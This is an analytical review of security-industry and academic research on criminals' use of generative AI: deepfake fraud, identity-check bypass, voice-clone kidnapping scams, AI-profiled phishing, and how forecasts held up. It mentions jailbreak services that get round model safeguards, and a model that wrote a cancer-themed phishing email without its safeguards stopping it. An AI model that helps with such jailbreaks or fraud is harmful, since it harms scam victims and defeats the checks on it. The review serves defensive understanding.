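In July 2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini described deepfake software that criminals could run themselves. Deepfake 3D Pro made a talking avatar from a photo, Deepfake AI put a new face into a recorded video, and two other programs replaced a face during a live call. They based these descriptions on advertisements and demonstrations, and reported no tests of their own. They also found a program that supposedly turned anyone's ordinary photo into a nude, and warned that private citizens were now targets as well as celebrities. They believed that video deepfakes would do more damage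 than chatbots because they made new scams possible, while chatbots mainly improved old ones.

*Generative AI in Elections* (Sancho and Ciancaglini, 2024) describes how criminals could use a language model to find voters with strong political views, gather them in a social media group, and send each one a personal appeal from a fake candidate for a bogus fundraiser or cryptocurrency. Writing 12 days before the US presidential election, Sancho and Ciancaglini thought a surge in such scams was probable, especially around that vote, but said they had not seen many examples. Their survey of deepfake crime the following July includes no election-themed fraud, so it gives no sign that the surge took place.

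### The July 2025 report

That survey, TrendAI's *Deepfake It ‘til You Make It*, is the team's most detailed work on the subject. Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini found that some of the criminal deepfake tools they had seen in 2024 were no longer in use. They thought general-purpose software had probably made them obsolete, and listed 25 products for producing voices, videos and nude images. The prices reported over the years show how cheap the technology had become:

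| Reported | What the buyer got | Price |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | A video fake from an underground seller | About US$500, sometimes much more |
| May 2024 | A made-to-order fake | US$10 an image to US$500 a minute of video |
| October 2024 | Deepfake 3D Pro | US$160 for life |
| October 2024 | A program that replaces faces in live calls | About US$200 for life |
| October 2024 | Deepfake AI | US$400 |
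| July 2025 | Commercial voice cloning | From US$5 a month |
| July 2025 | Open-source software that replaces faces in live calls | Free |

These prices show that cost was no longer much of an obstacle, though they are not strictly comparable. A buyer who paid US$500 a minute got somebody else's labour, while a subscriber has to do the work.

The evidence from the underground consists mainly of three forum posts. In November 2024, a user shared detailed instructions for making fake videos with a free program. In December, a seller offered a package for passing identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, dating sites and online casinos. The package supposedly included manuals, a private deepfake program and fake camera apps. In January 2025, another seller offered made-to-order images for the same purpose and claimed to have beaten the checks at two exchanges.

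The report emphasises that criminals exploit inexpensive commercial services, but most of the deepfake programs named in the posts are open-source, so anyone can download and alter them without a subscription. The report shows that the commercial services would be useful to fraudsters, but it provides much less evidence that fraudsters use them.

#### Identity checks

Sancho and his co-authors thought that passing KYC checks was probably the biggest criminal use of deepfakes, since an account in a false name lets criminals launder money. It also takes less preparation than most fraud against companies, because the criminal does not have to research an employee and can try the same fake at several banks. The report gives no count of posts about each type of fraud, so this ranking is an impression. It may also exaggerate the share of KYC fraud, because people advertise it as a service, while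 someone who clones a voice for their own scam has no reason to mention it on a forum.

According to Ciancaglini and Sancho, by the end of 2025 criminals were altering their faces live during video identity checks and developing ways around liveness detection, software that tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. This finding has some support from outside the company. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) relays a talk that Eric Huber of TD Bank gave at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Huber described a kit that Nigerian fraud rings use to forge photos of people holding identity cards. The kit also adds false location data, so a picture from Nigeria appears to come from Sydney.

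#### Executives and job applicants

Fraud against a particular company takes more preparation. In the largest known case, made public in February 2024, an employee of a Hong Kong company joined a video conference with a fake senior executive and other fake colleagues. The company lost US$25 million. A single success can bring in a large sum, but one case doesn't establish how often such attempts succeed.

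False job applicants take longer to make money. The applicant copies a real person's appearance and CV, often from LinkedIn, and applies for a remote job. During the interview, a program replaces the applicant's face while a chatbot supplies answers to technical questions. Once hired, the impostor draws a salary for some months before stealing data or installing ransomware.

In the best example from the team's work, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe North Korean state-backed operatives who used invented work histories and AI-enhanced photos to get jobs at foreign companies. Some kept the jobs for years, and the operatives' salaries went to the regime. As with state-backed malware, a state's use of the scheme is not evidence that ordinary criminals would find it worthwhile.

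#### Fraud and extortion against individuals

Other frauds reach many people with little research. In fake advertisements, a celebrity or business leader appears to recommend a worthless cryptocurrency. In romance scams, the criminal spends weeks or months gaining a victim's trust and uses fake video to support an invented identity.

TrendAI reports from its own data that "attempted scam video scenarios using deepfakes" rose from 4% in February 2025 to 24% in March. It does not give the number of cases or say what the percentages are based on, and two months are too few to establish a trend. Arrests are better evidence that organised groups use the technology. Hong Kong police arrested 27 people in October 2024 over romance scams that used deepfakes, and Spanish police arrested six in 2025 over investment advertisements with fake celebrities. The authors believed that most criminal effort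 went into attacking organisations, but both groups defrauded individuals.

The extortion scenario from 2020 also came true, in a simpler form than predicted. A blackmailer no longer needs to persuade someone to send an intimate picture, because "nudifying" apps can produce one from a photo on social media. Some of these apps are free, and others cost a few dollars a month. Ciancaglini and Sancho were particularly worried about teenagers. They also warned that the growing volume of AI-generated images of child abuse makes it harder for police to find the real children who need help.

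#### The recommendations

Sancho and his co-authors direct most of their advice at the companies that make deepfake software. They want these companies to verify users' identities, ask for a justification when someone uses another person's likeness, filter requests, mark the output as AI-generated and keep records that could serve as evidence. Some companies already add watermarks but often remove them for paying customers, so a fraudster could presumably avoid them for US$10. The larger problem is that open-source programs, which appeared most often in the forum posts, run on the user's own computer, where no company can check identities or keep records.

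Trend Micro's *AI-Generated Media Drives Real-World Fraud, Identity Theft, and Business Compromise* (2025) recommends that other businesses train staff, review how they confirm people's identities and consider detection software. Sancho commented there that businesses not preparing for deepfakes were "already behind". Trend Micro sells detection software, and the July 2025 report recommends it but describes it as not foolproof. The 2020 study illustrates the difficulty of detection with an example from 2018, when researchers noticed that faces in deepfakes did not blink normally, because most training photos showed people with open eyes. Soon after they published this, deepfakes appeared that blinked better.

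The July 2025 report ends by proposing a "zero-trust" approach, in which people treat content as suspect until something proves it authentic. It acknowledges that people may also start to dismiss genuine recordings. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had already described how serious that could be. In late 2018, Gabon's president appeared in a video after months out of public view. The video was probably real, but rumours spread that it was a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup.

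### Cloned voices and virtual kidnapping

In a virtual kidnapping, a criminal phones someone, claims to be holding a relative, often a son or daughter, and demands a ransom. The relative is safe and knows nothing about it. Criminals ran this scam before AI, but they can now play a clip in which the relative's cloned voice seems to plead for help. A few seconds of speech from a social media video can be enough to clone a voice. In the related "stranded traveller" scam, the criminal takes over an email account and asks its owner's contacts for emergency money, sometimes using a cloned voice to support the story.

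TrendAI explained in 2024 that criminals prefer audio to video for this purpose because it is cheaper, requires less material and is more convincing to people who know the person well. The victim's panic presumably helps too, since a frightened parent is unlikely to listen for small faults.

In a 2026 interview for Techzine's *Identity has become malleable for cyber attackers*, Sancho mentioned deepfakes, virtual kidnapping and extortion based on personal information. He called voice phishing "extremely mature" and said it costs criminals almost nothing to set up. His main advice was that organisations should assume criminals will target them and can deceive them. He also thought falling for a scam still carried too much stigma.

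This is sensible, but it does not tell anyone how to respond to a suspicious call. The 2020 study recommends hanging up and calling the person back, which works unless the criminals can redirect phone calls. The same method would expose most virtual kidnappings, provided that the relative answers.

Outside evidence supports the 2023 forecast that voice fakes would spread before video. In *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026), Jessica Barker of the security consultancy Cygenta says that attackers use voice cloning more often than video, which they generally keep for specific, valuable targets. The Hong Kong fraud fits this pattern. It also makes the July 2024 claim about video look partly right, since video may cause some of the largest single losses without being the most common method.

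Ciancaglini and Sancho were unsure whether new video generators, such as OpenAI's Sora, would change this. These systems can generate a whole scene from a written description, which could be used as evidence of something that never happened. Computing costs, usage rules and watermarks were obstacles, but the two researchers expected them to be temporary.

### Scams built from public profiles and photos

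A convincing fake is more useful to a criminal who knows what the victim cares about. In February 2026, Sancho and Numaan Huq, another senior researcher at the company, published two experiments on how quickly AI can find this out.

For *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, Huq and Sancho collected public posts and pictures by senior staff at companies including their own. Their program, which one researcher built in a little over 24 hours, worked out each person's interests and position in the hierarchy, wrote emails about subjects likely to appeal to them, and guessed their work addresses. An AI coding assistant then produced a matching website in less than three minutes. It took less than half an hour to go from a company's name to personalised material for its whole leadership team.

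The second experiment, in Huq and Sancho's *From Holiday Snap to Custom Scam in 30 Minutes*, used photos from public Instagram accounts. The program examined each picture for clues such as signs, buildings, clothing and weather, and combined them into a profile. With about 30 photos of one person, it produced a personalised phishing page in less than 30 minutes. Two researchers had spent nearly a week on a similar exercise by hand the year before, so the program probably reduced the labour more than a hundredfold. One researcher took about three days to build the program, but an attacker would only have to build it once.

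In one result, the program inferred from a woman's photos that she had recovered from breast cancer, selected that as the best subject for reaching her, and wrote an email about recovery. The AI model's safeguards did not stop this because the subject itself is not suspicious.

The experiments measured speed, but Huq and Sancho do not report sending the messages to anyone, so there is no evidence of how many people would have believed them. They also do not report how often the profiles were wrong, or whether they were as good as the one the researchers had made by hand. One of their examples was a popular food vlogger, who reveals far more in public than most people do.

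A separate test supports at least part of the method. According to the OECD's *AI-Powered Image Analysis Enables Scammers to Infer Photo Locations and Personalize Attacks* (2026), the security company McAfee found that two freely available models could identify the location of 87% to 91% of travel photos without GPS data. Travel photos often include landmarks, so the models might do worse with pictures taken at home.

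Huq and Sancho concluded that personalised scams, once worthwhile only against valuable targets, could now reach ordinary people in large numbers. They also thought that, with some extra work, both programs could run with almost no human involvement. According to SmarterArticles, the criminals Huber described use software to suggest replies, translate and clone voices, but people still conduct the scams. Many of these people are trafficking victims, held in compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar and punished if they miss their targets. Gangs that can force people to work have less reason to pay for full automation.

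### How common deepfake fraud is

Trend Micro's researchers described criminal AI at the end of 2025 as operating on an "industrial scale", but their work on deepfakes does not estimate the number of victims or the money lost. The nearest independent figures come from surveys by the research company Gartner. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports that 41% of chief information security officers had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous year. *Beware of the fakes* (SC Media UK) gives a 2025 Gartner figure of almost two in three organisations.

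The surveys may have asked different questions of different people, so the difference between these numbers does not establish that attacks fell by a third. Both numbers also depend on victims recognising deepfakes. Good fakes are difficult to recognise, and an employee who has made an embarrassing mistake can easily claim that a deepfake was involved. The surveys suggest that attempts against organisations are common, but they do not measure how many succeed. They also leave out individuals, who are the targets of romance scams, virtual kidnapping and sextortion.

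Figures from other security companies measure supply more than harm. Group-IB found kits for creating false identities, with fake video and cloned voices, on sale for as little as US$5, according to SC Media's *Group-IB*. Group-IB also counted about 300,000 dark-web messages a year about criminal AI tools since 2023, up from fewer than 50,000 before 2022. The price is consistent with Trend Micro's findings, but the messages could as easily be advertisements, questions or complaints as signs of use.

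In May 2024, TrendAI predicted that "truly disruptive attacks" using generative AI would probably not become widespread for another 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in May 2026. The Gartner surveys suggest that deepfake attempts had become common by then, but TrendAI never specified which attacks it would count as disruptive, so it is hard to say whether the prediction was right.

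## How slowly criminals adopt AI, and how the forecasts held up

TrendAI's forecast of 12 to 24 months came from a general view of how criminals choose their tools. In the same article, Ciancaglini and Sancho set out three rules for criminals who work for money:

- Criminals want an easy life. They look for the least effort that will bring in a given sum, and they avoid unknowns that could land them in prison.
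- A new tool has to beat what already works. Criminals adopt it only if it offers a higher return than their existing method.
- Criminals prefer evolution to revolution. Anything unfamiliar adds risk, so they change part of a working scheme instead of replacing it.

Suppose a gang already has a phishing kit, a list of addresses and somebody to launder the money. It adopts a chatbot to translate its emails because the chatbot costs little, changes only one step and lets the gang target people in another country. Software that ran the whole operation might earn more, but the gang would have to learn it, trust its supplier and risk a steady income while testing it, so it has little reason to try while the old scheme still makes money. Ciancaglini and Sancho used similar reasoning to explain why sellers had turned to jailbreaks instead of building another WormGPT.

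The two researchers offered no data for the rules, which seem to summarise their experience. The rules also don't imply slow adoption by themselves. Under them, criminals should quickly adopt a tool that is cheap, safe and clearly more profitable, which may be why deepfakes for bypassing identity checks found a market before AI malware did. The researchers' case for slow adoption rested on a separate judgement that existing methods still worked well in 2024 and that AI added little to them.

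Ciancaglini and Sancho presented the findings in *Beyond the Hype*, a talk at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, on the day their article came out. According to SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024), they said criminals were "lagging way, way behind industry adoption", probably because they did not need AI. The researchers' own article cites a statistic that up to 92% of software developers used LLMs, but gives no equivalent figure for criminals.

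They also told SecurityWeek that criminals feared exposure. Microsoft and OpenAI had shown they could profile state-backed hackers from their ChatGPT questions and internet addresses. The researchers thought criminal groups could be profiled too, though less easily because they send fewer questions. Using AI can therefore increase a criminal's risk even when it works well, a risk that ordinary companies don't face.

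Robert McArdle, who directs Trend Micro's research on future cybercrime, gave the same three rules at the IRISSCON conference in Dublin. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Outpace Attackers in AI Adoption* (2024) reports his view that nobody had yet seen criminals use malware written entirely by AI or any of the novel AI attacks that researchers had simulated.

In December 2025, McArdle and his colleague Stephen Hilt used the rules, now called the "Three Laws of Cybercrime Adoption", to predict a more abrupt change. They expected a "nexus event", a surge in adoption once existing crimes brought in less money and a new technology satisfied all three laws. Their precedent was cryptocurrency, which transformed ransomware. They thought the underground was ready for another surge because better defences had made ransomware less successful. They expected it to start when a leading gang proved that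 AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were profitable.

Sancho had allowed for sudden change before. TrendAI's index lists a December 2022 ransomware study by Feike Hacquebord, Hilt and Sancho about how gradual changes could lead to drastic ones. But the nexus event makes the rules harder to test, because both slow and rapid uptake can be explained by whether the conditions have been met yet. A prediction that could fail would need an advance estimate of what criminals earn with and without AI, which Hilt and McArdle do not provide.

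### From little disruption to industrial crime

Sancho and Ciancaglini found little disruption in 2023 and called the pace of adoption "rather conservative". By July 2024 they described a "blazing pace".

On 18 November 2026, Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini published *Seven Principles Behind the Adoption of AI in Cybercrime*. According to TrendAI's summary, AI "has yet to create new cybercrime" but is "industrializing the old kind" by making it faster, cheaper and easier to scale. The principles cover where this is already happening and "where AI remains bounded".

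The claim that AI has created no new crime seems to conflict with the team's view in July 2024 that video deepfakes made new scams possible. Blackmail, impersonation and opening accounts in false names all existed before AI, so both can be true if "new" refers to the crime and not the method, although very little could ever count as new by that definition.

The bigger change is in scale. In May 2024 the researchers described criminal adoption of AI as slow and gradual, whereas "industrializing" implies that criminals now use it routinely and in volume. About three weeks earlier, Sandle (2026) had reported similar findings in *AI-as-a-service*, which described the criminal AI economy as shifting from developing AI toward sharing the tools, prompts and access needed to expand existing fraud.

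### Evidence from outside Trend Micro

Two academic studies from early 2026 support the finding that criminals were slow to adopt AI, at least until the end of 2025. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) used a search tool from Flare Systems, a company that monitors the criminal underground. The tool returned 12,707 discussion threads from January to July 2025. The researchers kept 163 of them, which contained messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

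They concluded that criminals were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". Only six of the 27 criminal AI products mentioned in the threads came up more than twice. Forum users complained about faulty code, worried that sellers might steal their data, and generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic were helping the police. Their ideas for malware were less promising than their ideas for fraud, such as call-centre software that suggests arguments to a scammer during a call.

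The researchers excluded several topics, so the small number of threads is not in itself evidence of low adoption. One excluded topic was sexual images made without the consent of the person shown, for which AI tools were already cheap and easy to find.

In a larger study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for AI-related words and obtained 97,895 threads, started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of the team read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found no evidence of "major structural disruption" and advised policymakers not to panic.

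Criminals had the most success with AI in activities they had already automated, such as running social media bots and filling websites with text to attract search traffic. Skilled programmers used chatbots in place of reference sheets, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than chatbots.

Hughes and colleagues explain the slow uptake differently from Sancho and Ciancaglini. They argue that most cybercrime requires little programming because criminals rent or copy what they need, so AI that writes code helps them little. The harder work is administrative, such as getting money out, dealing with customers and replacing accounts that platforms close. Criminals also lack investors who would pay for failed experiments. Unlike the three rules, this account gives a reason to expect AI to help with fraud before it helps much with hacking.

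AI has also made some criminals' work harder. Romance scammers complained that potential victims were talking to chatbots instead. After 2024, forum users said it was hard to find a jailbreak that worked for more than a week, which fits TrendAI's account of jailbreak services.

Janus (2026) takes the opposite view in *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)*, written for UNICRI, a partner in the 2020 report. She argues that criminals "often embrace new technologies faster than legitimate businesses" because regulation, ethics and the need for customers' trust do not hold them back. Companies do face those obstacles, but criminals face others, including dishonest sellers and AI companies that watch for misuse.

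Janus gives no AI adoption rate for criminals or for legitimate companies. Neither of her examples of AI malware, PromptLock and LameHug, is known to come from ordinary criminals. Her fraud examples, such as a French woman who lost €830,000 to scammers posing as a famous actor, are better evidence. They show that some criminals profit from using AI, but not that criminals adopted it before legitimate companies did.

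In *AI in cybersecurity*, also written for UNICRI, Kamga Ngatchou (2026) goes further, stating that even novices can launch "devastating attacks with just a few prompts". Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners reporting success with criminal chatbots.

Security companies have published figures that suggest faster growth, though these measure only how much criminals discuss AI tools and how many tools are on offer. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Cynthia Kaiser of the company Halcyon described a similar surge in AI crime tools on the dark web.

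TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, tries to measure AI adoption in crypto crime with an index scored out of 100. Faridi (2026), in *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime*, reports that the index rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026, which is still in TRM's "emerging" category. The score is not the percentage of crypto crimes that involve AI.

### Two objections to the evidence

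Trend Micro's researchers and both academic teams rely heavily on criminals' posts that others can read, but a gang with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that some of the supposed criminals are undercover analysts who have to keep posting to remain credible, which could exaggerate interest in AI.

Hughes and colleagues reply that if criminals had found something useful, a trade in tools, adaptations or services would normally have appeared on the forums. This is a good answer for methods worth selling, but a weaker one when a gang earns more by using a method than by sharing it. Their data contain little about deepfake fraud against companies, which they think is confined to more professional groups. Nobody could have inferred the US$25 million fraud in Hong Kong from forums like these. The forum studies are good evidence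 that AI had not transformed ordinary, small-scale cybercrime by the end of 2025, but much weaker evidence about the best-organised groups.

The other objection is that security companies profit from alarm. Kranz argues in *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI* that Trend Micro has a commercial interest in exaggerating AI because it sells AI-based tools. Dupont and colleagues criticise the wider industry for marketing based on fear. They cite a claim that 80% of ransomware used AI, which experienced security professionals quickly debunked. One of them, Paquette, works in the industry, at Flare Systems.

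Commercial interest poorly explains the finding that criminals adopt AI slowly, since this does little to frighten customers. In 2024, Ciancaglini and Sancho told organisations that they "might have more time than they think" to prepare. Commercial interest better explains some of Trend Micro's other messages. Nkhwashu (2026), in *AI lowers barrier to sophisticated cyber attacks*, quotes Emmanuel Tzingakis, a technical manager at TrendAI: "It's no longer about skill. It's about how much imagination you have." In the same month, Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026) described "machine-speed" attacks by autonomous AI as already a reality. Hilt and McArdle end their article by recommending the company's products.

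### Whether better models changed criminal practice in 2026

Both academic datasets end before a large improvement in AI's hacking ability. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and combine them into attacks about as well as highly skilled human researchers. The company did not release it to the public. According to Sophos' *AI in the underground*, some established forum members were sceptical, while many others speculated about what generative AI might make possible.

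From January 2026, the Sophos researchers also saw more criminals advertising for specialists who could operate AI for them. One seller offered a version of Cobalt Strike, an established program for controlling hacked computers, that connects to Claude. The researchers did not test the products and thought such features mainly added convenience. Only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their toolkits.

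Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless says that AI-assisted social engineering, the manipulation of people, has moved "from experimental to operational". According to the report, AI lets criminals carry out the same deceptions as before at greater scale and in better language. Sancho and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion in November.

There is less evidence of change in hacking itself. Sophos reports that a forum administrator described how an attacker used Claude against Mexican government networks and stole data. *The Rise of AI in Cyber Crime and Defense Strategies*, an unsigned Value the Markets article, describes criminals who used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool. The attack bypassed two-factor authentication, but investigators and the software's maker stopped the criminals before they could use it widely.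 If this second-hand account is accurate, some criminals now use AI for skilled work of a kind absent from the earlier forum studies.

Governments have reacted more visibly. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut its mandatory deadline for fixing the highest-risk flaws to three days. The same month, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that advanced models could soon enable highly destructive attacks (IBTimes UK, *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat*, 2026). In *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, Poireault (2026) reports that Britain's cyber chief thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to be used in ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. Both warnings are forecasts, not evidence of what criminals do now.

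Sancho's rules give some reason to take the warnings seriously. According to TrendAI, an October 2026 study he co-wrote found that access to victims' systems, not the ransomware itself, had become the core commodity in the ransomware economy. A model that could break into networks cheaply would therefore lower the cost of what these criminals value most. It might then be a better option than their existing methods, if they could use it without being noticed.

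### Scoring the forecasts

The table covers the main forecasts except those about deepfakes. For the 2020 scenarios, "came true" means only that criminals have since done what the authors described.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals will use language models for phishing and spam, including in more languages | November 2020 | Came true | Two criminal toolkits added ChatGPT, and TrendAI found that translation opened new markets |
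| Developers will sell AI crime tools as a service | November 2020 | Came true | Jailbreak services were on sale by May 2024 |
| Language models will create a new generation of unskilled malware writers | November 2020 | Largely unfulfilled by the end of 2025 | Hughes and colleagues found that beginners gained little |
| Software will take over part of scam conversations | November 2020 | Partly came true | Dupont and colleagues and Sophos found AI callers on sale, but people still conduct many scams |
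| Malware will search documents intelligently | November 2020 | Partly came true | QUIETVAULT uses AI to look for data worth stealing |
| AI-supported ransomware will choose its own targets and methods | November 2020 | No confirmed criminal example in Trend Micro's work | PromptLock was an academic demonstration |
| Criminals will exploit self-driving cars and tiny armed drones | November 2020 | No score possible | The authors set no deadline |
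| Jailbreak services will become a business | August 2023 | Came true | TrendAI described several of them nine months later |
| Criminal services will use a wider range of models | May 2024 | Came true | Xanthorox used Gemini, and KawaiiGPT used several companies' models |
| Truly disruptive attacks will not be widespread for 12 to 24 months | May 2024 | Consistent with evidence to December 2025; no clear score after that | Hughes and colleagues found no major disruption |
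| A "nexus event" will bring rapid adoption of AI agents | December 2025 | No score possible | Hilt and McArdle gave no date |

The forecast about jailbreak services was specific and soon proved correct, but it was fairly safe because Evil-GPT already appeared to offer something similar. The 2020 successes are also less impressive because they came from a long list of undated possibilities, some of which were likely to come true.

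Trend Micro still knew of no dedicated criminal LLM in September 2025, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Cybercriminals turning to AI, experts warn at Decode 2025* (2025). This does not show that the researchers were wrong, because they had said only that a successor to WormGPT was possible.

The forecast about disruptive attacks is the hardest to judge. It was that such attacks would probably remain uncommon for 24 months, not that they would become common afterwards. The data from Hughes and colleagues support it for the forums they studied, but cover only 19 of those months and exclude the period between December 2025 and May 2026.
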